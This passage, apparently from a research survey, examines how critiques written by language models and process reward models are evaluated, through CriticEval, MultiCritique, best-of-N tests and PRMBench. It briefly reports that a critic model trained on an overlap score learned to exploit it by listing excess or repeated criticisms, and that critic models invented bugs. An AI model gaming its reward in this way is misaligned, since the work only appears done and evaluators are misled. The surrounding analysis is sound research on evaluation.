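| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 (27%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |

Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with the second method for training, partly because it costs less. Its accuracy was 86%, but with only 49 critiques the confidence interval runs from about 73% to 93%. GPT-4o mini's 27% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may have approved nearly every critique in a sample where most were wrong. If so, rejecting every critique would have matched Gemini's 73% in the first column. The paper doesn't report how many of the 49 critiques were right, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

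A model trained on an overlap score can also learn to exploit it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, the model learned to list too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. When they rewarded F1, a model trained for long enough learned to repeat the same criticism. They then changed the scoring prompt to check for repeated arguments first.

#### CriticEval: an overall score

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers nine tasks, including mathematics and code. GPT-4 scores each critique from 1 to 10 against a reference critique, whose score is fixed at 8. GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, and people reviewed and revised them.

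GPT-4-turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 when it saw the reference and 0.47 when it didn't. Human raters averaged 0.79. The reference made almost no difference for GPT-3.5-turbo (0.17 against 0.16), so a good reference doesn't make up for a weak judge.

An overall score lets GPT-4 give credit for a true fault that the reference critique omits, but readers can't tell from the score whether it did. GPT-4 may also favor critiques that resemble the reference. GPT-4-turbo's critiques of single responses scored 7.84, and the next best model in the main comparison scored 6.03. Part of that gap probably reflects real ability, but GPT-4-turbo may also have benefited because the references began as its drafts and GPT-4 did the scoring.

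Critiques of high-quality responses are harder to write and probably omit more errors. Annotators classed 20% of the errors in these responses as obvious and 48% as subtle, compared with 75% and 9% in low-quality responses. The models' critiques also scored lower on average for high-quality responses (4.66) than for low-quality ones (5.14), and missed errors were among their most frequent failures. Reference critiques of high-quality responses therefore need closer checking.

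### MultiCritique: classifying the faults in a critique

Precision and overall scores don't show what kind of mistake a critique makes. A second paper from much the same group, *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), addresses this with a method called MultiCritique, which collects critiques of the same response from four models. Each criticism gives the location of a flaw, a description, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested revision. GPT-4 then reads all four critiques and sorts every criticism into one of seven classes, one for sound criticisms and six for faulty ones.

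| Class | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Accurate and helpful | 0 |
| Criticises something that has no flaw | 5 |
| Describes the flaw wrongly | 4 |
| Suggests a wrong revision | 4 |
| Names the wrong criterion | 2 |
| Gives the wrong severity | 1 |
| Makes a reasonable suggestion that doesn't help | 1 |

The constructed critique of math-22 belongs in the third row, because step 2 has a flaw but the description of it is false. The invented fault in step 3 belongs in the second row. Their penalties add up to 9. A critique that makes no criticisms scores 0, the same as a perfect one, because the classes describe only what a critique contains. The scheme therefore measures something like precision, and finding missed faults requires another source of information. MultiCritique gets some of that information from the other models' critiques, which GPT-4 merges into a final version after removing or correcting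 the faulty parts.

Lan and colleagues also used the penalties to form pairs of better and worse critiques for training. Because they didn't fully trust GPT-4's classes, they kept a pair only if the critique with the lower penalty also led to better revisions on average. Training on these pairs raised their critic's CriticEval score for written feedback from 5.71 to 6.07. Training on the unfiltered pairs lowered it to 4.84, which suggests that many of the class-based preferences were wrong or at least unhelpful.

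### Human ratings of critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to critique code and had people judge the critiques. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for output that people rate highly. When the code contained errors that language models had made naturally, rather than bugs inserted for a test, reviewers preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

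The 63% figure measures preference, not accuracy. A reviewer may prefer a critique that finds two real bugs and invents a third to one that finds one real bug and invents none. McAleese and colleagues report that their critic models invented bugs, and warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but invented fewer. A human check can therefore reduce false claims without missing many more real bugs, at least when the reviewer can test the claims.

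The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although the critics were trained on code and most of this data wasn't code. An evaluator who used the human ratings as the reference would have counted all these real errors as invented. To avoid this, an evaluator can have an expert check the claims that don't match the reference and add the true ones to it. *Beyond Majority Vote* does something similar by sending every objection to an adjudicator.

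### Whether a critique leads to a better revision

A developer can test a critique without judging its text by giving the critique to a model, the reviser, and checking whether the revised solution is correct. In mathematics and code, this requires only a known answer or a set of tests. *CriticEval* includes this check for critiques from different sources. The table shows the share of revisions in mathematics and code that were correct.

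| Source of the critique | InternLM2-20B revises | Llama2-70B revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 drafts revised by people | 50.5% | 42.3% |

Better critiques clearly helped these two models, which are weak by later standards. Averaged over all the models tested, 43.7% of revisions were correct with the human-revised critiques, 14.4% with no critique and 13.0% with the model's own critique.

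The large gain from the human-revised critiques could come from critiques that give away the answer or the corrected step, rather than from better explanations. GPT-4 had the known answers when it drafted the critiques for mathematics and code. For math-22, a reviser given "the answer should be 152" can succeed even if the rest of the critique is false.

A strong reviser causes a different problem, because it can succeed in spite of a bad critique. If it reads that 180° − 208° should be 28°, it may check the subtraction, find the false identity and solve the problem correctly. Let p be the share of critiques that are right, g the reviser's success rate after a right critique and w its success rate after a wrong one. Its overall success rate is then

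s = pg + (1 − p)w.

The effect of better critiques depends on the difference between g and w:

| Reviser | g | w | Success if half the critiques are right | Success if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 30% | 46% |
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 90% | 94% |

The same improvement in the critiques raises the weak reviser's result by 16 points and the strong reviser's by four. With 500 problems, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. For the strong reviser, this makes the estimated share of right critiques uncertain by about 26 points either way, even if g and w are known exactly.

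Wang and colleagues used a strong reviser, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but told it to make only the changes that the critiques called for. On 500 competition problems, it reached 68.4% with critiques from the model trained on human critiques and 67.0% with critiques from a model trained only on verdicts. Gemini could presumably have solved many more of these problems by itself, so it seems to have followed the instruction. But the 1.4-point difference is too small to show that one set of critiques was more accurate. The gap was larger on a set of programming problems, 87.2% against 82.3%.

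Even a valid critique can fail this test, because a weak reviser may understand an error without being able to fix it. *CriticEval* therefore separates errors that are hard to find from errors that are hard to repair. The two measures can also show different effects of training. After reinforcement learning, the MultiCritique model's written feedback scored higher on both types of mathematical task, rising from 4.64 to 5.70 on ordinary step-by-step solutions, but the share of correct revisions across mathematics and code together stayed at 19.3%. Lan and colleagues conclude that revision results are unstable in these subjects. Alternatively, the new critiques may have received higher scores from GPT-4 without being more useful.

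A more informative design gives the same reviser the real critique, no critique, or a critique with the right location and a false reason. If the reviser does equally well with the false reason, its success isn't evidence that the real critiques explain the errors correctly. Removing final answers and corrected steps from all the critiques would show how much of the gain depends on them.

### When models judge other models' critiques

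All of these methods use a language model at some stage, and often the same one at several stages.

| Method | Source of the reference | Judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Students judged the claims in 300 critiques |
| CriticEval | GPT-4-turbo drafts, revised by people | GPT-4 | People rated the quality of critiques |
| MultiCritique | No reference critique; four models' critiques are compared | GPT-4, also one of the four critics | People defined the classes and penalties |
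| Wang and colleagues | People | GPT-5 mini | Researchers labelled 49 critiques |

As with step labels, a judge's random mistakes make good critiques look worse, while mistakes it shares with the critic make bad critiques look better. For example, a judge that makes QwQ's mistake of treating symmetry about 180° as unrelated to evenness will mark QwQ's claim as true. Shared mistakes may have affected Wang and colleagues' figures on flawed critiques, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the critiques, including its own. It found a lower rate of flawed critiques for itself than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

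A human check of the judge is independent only if the annotators write down the faults they find before they see the critique or the model's reference. In MetaCritique, the students who did the checking started from GPT-4's references.

The sample should also include solutions without errors. All the answers in MetaCritique's test set were flawed, so it can't be used to measure how often a critic invents a fault in correct work. Some claims can be checked by machine. A calculator can confirm that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and a program can run the input that supposedly triggers a bug. Experts can then spend their time on claims such as QwQ's remark that an identity doesn't apply. The model-written critiques in Sun and colleagues' data averaged 8.1 claims each, so even auditing 50 critiques would require about 400 true-or-false judgments.

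## Whether best-of-N gains show that step labels are accurate

Best-of-N tests step labels by final answers, much as revision tests a critique. A PRM trained on the labels picks one of N solutions to each problem, and the researcher needs only an answer key to score its choices. This was the usual way to evaluate a PRM before ProcessBench. But the scoring doesn't check the steps in the chosen solutions, so a better score is evidence of more accurate step labels only if correct answers mostly come from sound reasoning.

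### Right answers from flawed solutions

Right answers mostly come from sound reasoning on easy problems, but often don't on hard ones. Zheng and colleagues report how many of the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with right final answers have a wrong step.

| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
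| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rises with problem difficulty for all the models that wrote the solutions, and none has a notably higher rate than the others. Many competition problems ask only for a number, so a model can reach the right answer by trying a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues, which leaves a gap in the argument.

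These shares come from models from 2024 or earlier and cover only the solutions on which enough annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they manually checked solutions with correct final answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that generated the candidates for their main best-of-N tests. Agents also succeed despite mistakes. In the successful trajectories of AgentProcessBench, the share of wrong steps ranges from 3.8% on BFCL to 14.0% on HotpotQA.

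Suppose all eight candidate solutions to a problem contain a wrong step, but three of them have the right answer. A scorer that recognises right answers but ignores the steps will always choose one of those three. A perfectly accurate step scorer rejects all eight, and if it then has to choose at random, it picks one with the right answer 37.5% of the time. The first scorer therefore gets a much higher best-of-N result on this problem, even though only the second judges the steps correctly.

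A real PRM would probably do better than random here, because it might score a solution with a small slip above one with a serious error. The example also assumes that none of the eight candidates is sound. If one were, the accurate step scorer would choose it and get the right answer. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often a set of candidates includes a right answer but no sound solution. The table estimates this from the ProcessBench shares, assuming that the eight candidates are independent.

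| Share of right-answer solutions with a flaw | Sets with a right answer but no sound solution, if 20% of candidates are right | The same, if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (GSM8K) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 18.8% (MATH) | 7% | 1% |
| 32.2% (OlympiadBench) | 14% | 3% |
| 51.8% (Omni-MATH) | 28% | 11% |

The mismatch hardly matters for a model that solves half of the MATH problems, but it could affect more than a quarter of the problems for a model that finds the right answer to an olympiad problem one time in five. Candidates for the same problem also tend to share a flaw, which makes affected sets more common than the table suggests.

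### The Qwen best-of-8 results

Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-8 with the four PRMs they had compared on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the candidates, and each PRM scored a solution by multiplying its step scores. The results are averages over seven problem sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads and university science.

| Source of labels | Best-of-8 average | Rank on best-of-8 | Rank on ProcessBench |
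|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 65.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Judge, Qwen team's data | 65.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human, PRM800K | 64.9 | 3 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 4 | 4 |
| No PRM, majority vote | 66.2 | – | – |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data ranks last on both measures, but the order of the other three is reversed. So three of the six possible pairs of PRMs are in the same order on both measures and three are in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on this count, is therefore zero. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.2.

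The reversal is weak evidence that accurate labels make a PRM worse at choosing answers. With only four PRMs, even perfect agreement between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. The best-of-8 differences are also small. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels leads the one trained on human labels by 1.0 points, but by less than 0.4 points without Minerva Math, where it got 13 more of the 272 problems right.

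In the team's preliminary work, the PRMs trained on hard and soft Monte Carlo labels tied on ProcessBench but averaged 65.5 and 64.4 on best-of-8, so a gap of one point means little. The results are therefore better evidence that best-of-8 could not distinguish between these PRMs than that it ranked them in the wrong order.

None of the four PRMs did better than a majority vote, which uses no reward model. At least one of the eight candidates was right on 74.7% of problems, so better selection could have raised accuracy considerably. A developer who compared the PRMs only with a single sample could present any of the four as a success.

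Monte Carlo labels have one advantage in this test. The last step of a solution usually states the final answer, so any continuation from it should give the same answer. The Monte Carlo label on that step then records whether the answer is right, which is what best-of-N measures. Judge and human labels mark whether the reasoning is correct, so a flawed solution counts as an error under both even if its answer is right. A PRM can therefore learn to recognise right answers from Monte Carlo labels even if the labels on earlier steps are poor.

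### What PRMs reward when they choose

A PRM can overlook flaws in solutions with right answers without lowering its best-of-N score, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this inflates the results. To measure how often PRMs overlook such flaws, they counted how often each one located the first error in the 521 flawed solutions with right answers from ProcessBench. They averaged the rates for the four problem sets, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The table pools all 521 solutions instead.

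| PRM | Errors located in flawed solutions with right answers | Best-of-8 average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 19 (4%) | 64.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 86 (17%) | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 174 (33%) | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 290 (56%) | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 342 (66%) | 69.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels located nine times as many of these errors as the one trained on Math-Shepherd data, but its best-of-8 average was only 0.6 points higher. The count is strict, because a PRM gets no credit for giving a low score to a step other than the one with the error, although that low score could still keep it from choosing the solution. Even so, best-of-8 barely reflects a large difference in the ability to find errors.

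The position of the lowest step score also indicates what a PRM responds to. When a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest, the lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen. For four of the released PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM), the lowest score was on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If it were equally likely to be on any step, it would be on the final step in 12.5% of eight-step solutions. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's two released PRMs.

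Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising PRMs for best-of-N has turned them into something close to outcome reward models. The scores do suggest that these four PRMs weight the final answer heavily, but the cause may simply be their training labels. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the EurusPRMs derive their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole responses. The last step can also legitimately have the lowest score if a PRM scores the whole prefix and becomes more certain of an error it has already detected as the consequences appear.

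Best-of-8 results can't show which of two models is better at finding wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution. It averaged 68.9 on best-of-8, compared with 69.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and was ahead by 0.1 points when a larger model wrote the candidates. To test it on ProcessBench, the researchers had it score the partial solution after each step. Its F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

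### How the step scores are combined

A best-of-N result also depends on how the developer combines the step scores into one, a choice separate from the labels. Suppose a PRM scores two candidates. Candidate A has a wrong second step but the right answer. Candidate B is sound until its last step, where a mistake leads to the wrong answer.

| Rule | A: 0.90, 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 | B: 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 | Choice |
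|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.23 | 0.24 | B, wrong answer |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.40 | B, wrong answer |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.74 | A, right answer |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.40 | A, right answer |

The PRM is right about both errors, but whether it selects the correct solution depends on the rule for combining step scores. Solution length can also affect the selection. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67, while five steps that each score 0.93 have a product of 0.70, so the product ranks the shorter solution higher even though each of its steps scores lower.

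Zhang and colleagues compared three rules on the same candidates.

| PRM | Product | Lowest score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

Which of the first two rows ranks higher depends on the rule. The PRM trained on human labels is ahead by 0.6 or 0.7 points with the product or the lowest score, but the one trained on Monte Carlo labels is ahead by 0.7 with the last score. A developer could therefore report either source of labels as the better one by changing the rule, without retraining either PRM.

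Zhang and colleagues recommend the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and report that it did significantly better than the other rules for several of them. Their detailed results support this less clearly. Four of the PRMs were trained on Math-Shepherd-type labels, and the last score was the best rule for only one of them, the one listed first. Even for that PRM, the last score was the worst rule when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates, though only by 0.2 points.

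Best-of-N gains also depend on the model that writes the candidate solutions, even when the reward model's training labels stay the same. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the majority vote by 1.4 points when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, but was 0.3 points below it when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote them.

Li and colleagues produced a larger change with the same labels. Their BetaPRM predicts both the chance that a step leads to the right answer and how reliable that prediction is. They trained it on the same Monte Carlo data as a standard PRM, but with a different training objective. The data consisted of problems with images, with sixteen continuations per step. To choose a solution, they averaged each candidate's step scores and subtracted a penalty for every step with an unreliable prediction.

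| Base model | Change in best-of-16 average | Step-level F1, standard PRM | Step-level F1, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | +1.29 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | +1.46 | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +3.37 | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.66 | 62.23 | 62.91 |

The largest improvement in best-of-16 came with the only decrease in F1. All these changes in best-of-16 are larger than the 1.0-point gap between the human and Monte Carlo labels in the Qwen comparison, and none is due to better labels.

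### Seven PRMs on PRMBench

Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with PRMBench, the benchmark of inserted errors. They sampled eight solutions per problem from QwQ, used seven PRMs to select among them, and compared the results with each PRM's PRMScore.

| PRM | Best-of-8 average | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 75.1 | 65.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 74.3 | 47.0 |
| MATHMinos-7B | 73.7 | 54.2 |
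| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 73.0 | 54.2 |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 72.8 | 52.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 72.7 | 60.1 |

They measured the relationship with Somers' D, a rank correlation that compares the order of pairs, as Kendall's tau does, and found practically none (−0.05). Math-Shepherd-7B, for example, has the lowest PRMScore but the second-best best-of-8 result.

Seven PRMs are too few to establish that the two measures are unrelated. In the rounded figures, the measures rank ten of the 21 pairs of PRMs in the same order and ten in the opposite order, with one tie, so the reported correlation of −0.05 reflects a difference of a single pair. Chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.7, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. Removing one PRM also changes the result considerably. The correlation is about 0.27 without Math-Shepherd-7B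 and about −0.27 without Skywork-PRM-7B. Using the paper's other PRMScore for Skywork, 36.2, would make the correlation across all seven PRMs about −0.48.

The standard deviation across the seven PRMs is 6.40 for PRMScore and 0.81 for best-of-8. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMBench distinguishes better between models. Only 2.4 points separate the first and last models on best-of-8, so chance could account for much of their order. But a wide spread doesn't by itself show that a benchmark measures the right thing. PRMScore depends on the threshold for accepting a step, whereas best-of-N needs no threshold because it only compares the scores of candidates for the same problem. Thresholds that suit PRMBench badly may therefore cause some of the spread in PRMScore and some of the disagreement between the two measures.

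Majority voting averaged only 56.1 here, far below every PRM. This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen study, where it beat all four PRMs trained on different labels. The candidates came from different models, which is another reason not to compare best-of-N gains across papers.

### Evidence that the two measures agree

Large improvements often appear in both best-of-N results and ProcessBench scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on consensus-filtered labels, scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, the best results among PRMs of its size in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. It was also the only PRM of that size to beat the majority vote. Changing the labelling rule to use stricter thresholds, or soft labels after filtering, lowered both scores.

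Across all eleven PRMs in that comparison, best-of-8 and ProcessBench scores are positively correlated. The two measures rank 38 of the 55 pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders, a rank correlation of about 0.45. Much of this correlation comes from the two PRMs that the Qwen team released, which are far ahead on both measures. Among the other nine, the correlation is only about 0.17.

Li and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. They tested their four base models as scorers before any PRM training. Training each one as a standard PRM on Monte Carlo labels then raised step-level F1 by 9 to 13 points and best-of-16 accuracy by 4 to 8 points, and the model that gained least on one measure also gained least on the other. The labels clearly contained useful information, so best-of-N can distinguish a PRM trained on informative labels from an untrained model, even though it ranks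 similar PRMs unreliably.

#### Step labels as a second opinion

AgentProcessBench tests the labels more directly, because it uses them to choose among attempts without a PRM. Fan and colleagues had five labellers choose among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA research tasks. The first method takes the first attempt that the labeller judges successful. The second takes the attempt with the highest share of steps labelled +1. The third uses the step labels to choose among the attempts judged successful. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the table gives the number of tasks solved out of what appears to be 53.

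| Labeller | Outcome judgment | Share of positive steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 19 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 30 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30 | 29 | 31 |

For all five labellers, adding step labels to the outcome judgment raised the number of tasks solved by one to eight. A majority vote solved 26 tasks, and 41 had at least one successful attempt. Step labels alone did better than the outcome judgment for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for the other three.

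The outcome judgment is an easy baseline to improve on because it doesn't rank the attempts judged successful. If a labeller judges five of the eight attempts successful, the method takes whichever comes first. A rating of how likely each attempt was to have succeeded might have helped as much as the step labels did. Two of the five gains amount to a single task each.

In seven of the ten pairs of labellers, the one with the higher step accuracy on GAIA also solved more tasks with the combined method. The main exception is DeepSeek-V3.2, which had slightly lower step accuracy with thinking than without (60.2% against 61.8%) but solved eight more tasks.

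Fan and colleagues also tried dropping their rule that a step depending on an earlier mistake gets −1. When the labellers judged each step independently, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking fell from 34 tasks to 27 and Gemini from 31 to 28, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking improved from 26 to 28. Changing the definition of "correct" can therefore affect the selected answers as much as changing the labeller.

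Across the 20 models in the benchmark, those that labelled steps more accurately were also better at predicting whether an attempt had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. General ability probably explains much of this, because a strong model tends to be better at both tasks. General ability also helps explain why step accuracy and best-of-N results rise together when the labellers differ greatly in strength. The two may not rise together when a developer compares two ways of labelling with the same model.

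#### Reward models for whole responses

Benchmark scores and best-of-N results are much more closely related for reward models that score only whole responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other subjects. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The paper reports that scores on this benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-N results on other tests.

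That result doesn't transfer to step labels, because the benchmark task is a small best-of-N test. Choosing one good response out of four is very similar to choosing one out of sixteen, and neither requires the reward model to locate the error in a bad response, which is the ability ProcessBench and PRMBench measure.

Malik and colleagues also found that the benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. The trained model could end up considerably worse if the reward model came from a different model family or line of development, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. A disappointing result in reinforcement learning may therefore come from a poor match between the two models, whatever the quality of the labels.

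### When the right answer is all that matters

Best-of-N is the right test for the many developers who use a PRM only to select answers. If a system samples eight solutions and shows the user a number, the developer wants that number to be right. A PRM that predicts well whether final answers are correct is then more useful than one that penalizes gaps in the argument, and labelling errors that don't change which answer is selected do no harm. Reachability, which Monte Carlo labels estimate, may even be a better target for this purpose than the correctness of each step.

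This is a good argument for using best-of-N to choose a PRM, but it doesn't make the result a measure of label accuracy. It also raises the standard the PRM has to meet. If only the answer matters, the PRM should beat a majority vote and an outcome reward model, neither of which needs step labels. The comparison should use the same model, number of samples and scoring rule that the developer will use.

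The argument no longer applies when someone relies on the reasoning. A student who reads the chosen solution may learn the false step in it, and so may a language model trained on it. Most problems in Hard2Verify also have no single final answer to check. Someone has to grade the reasoning to run best-of-N on proofs, so the test loses its main advantage.

### When a gain is evidence about the labels

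As with ProcessBench scores, a developer can credit a best-of-N gain to the labels only if the two PRMs are otherwise identical. The PRMs must also choose from the same candidates, with a scoring rule that the developer fixed before seeing the results. The Qwen comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels meets most of these requirements, but its 0.6-point gap comes from only one trained PRM per label source. A convincing gain would exceed the variation between training runs and appear with candidates from more than one model.

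The result should also hold under a different scoring rule. If one set of labels does better with the product of the step scores and the other with the last step's score, as happened with PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, the comparison hasn't shown which labels are better. When the labels have different meanings, the developer can use separate problems to choose the best rule for each PRM, then compare the two PRMs on the test problems.

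The developer also needs a control without step labels, which is an outcome reward model trained on the same solutions using only the correctness of their final answers. If it chooses right answers as often as the PRM does, the step labels have not improved best-of-N accuracy. Lightman and colleagues' PRM did better than a control of this kind, which supports their labels more strongly than a gain over a single sample would.

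Even with these controls, a gain only shows that one set of labels was more useful for choosing answers. It doesn't give the error rate of either set, and training can average out random labelling errors. Someone has to read some of the solutions to learn whether the gain comes from better judgments of the reasoning.

One way to do this is to rescore the chosen solutions. Suppose two PRMs each choose a solution with the right answer on 300 of 500 problems, so their best-of-N scores are equal. Annotators then find a wrong step in 120 of the first PRM's 300 solutions and 45 of the second's. If only the solutions with no wrong steps count, the first PRM succeeds on 36% of the problems and the second on 51%. The annotators check at most 600 solutions, and fewer if the PRMs often choose the same one. A language model unrelated to the labeller could do some of the checking.

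A second design removes the influence of the final answer. The developer collects pairs of solutions that reach the right answer to the same problem, one that annotators found sound and one they found flawed, and counts how often the PRM scores the sound one higher. A scorer that only detects right answers would pick the sound solution about half the time.
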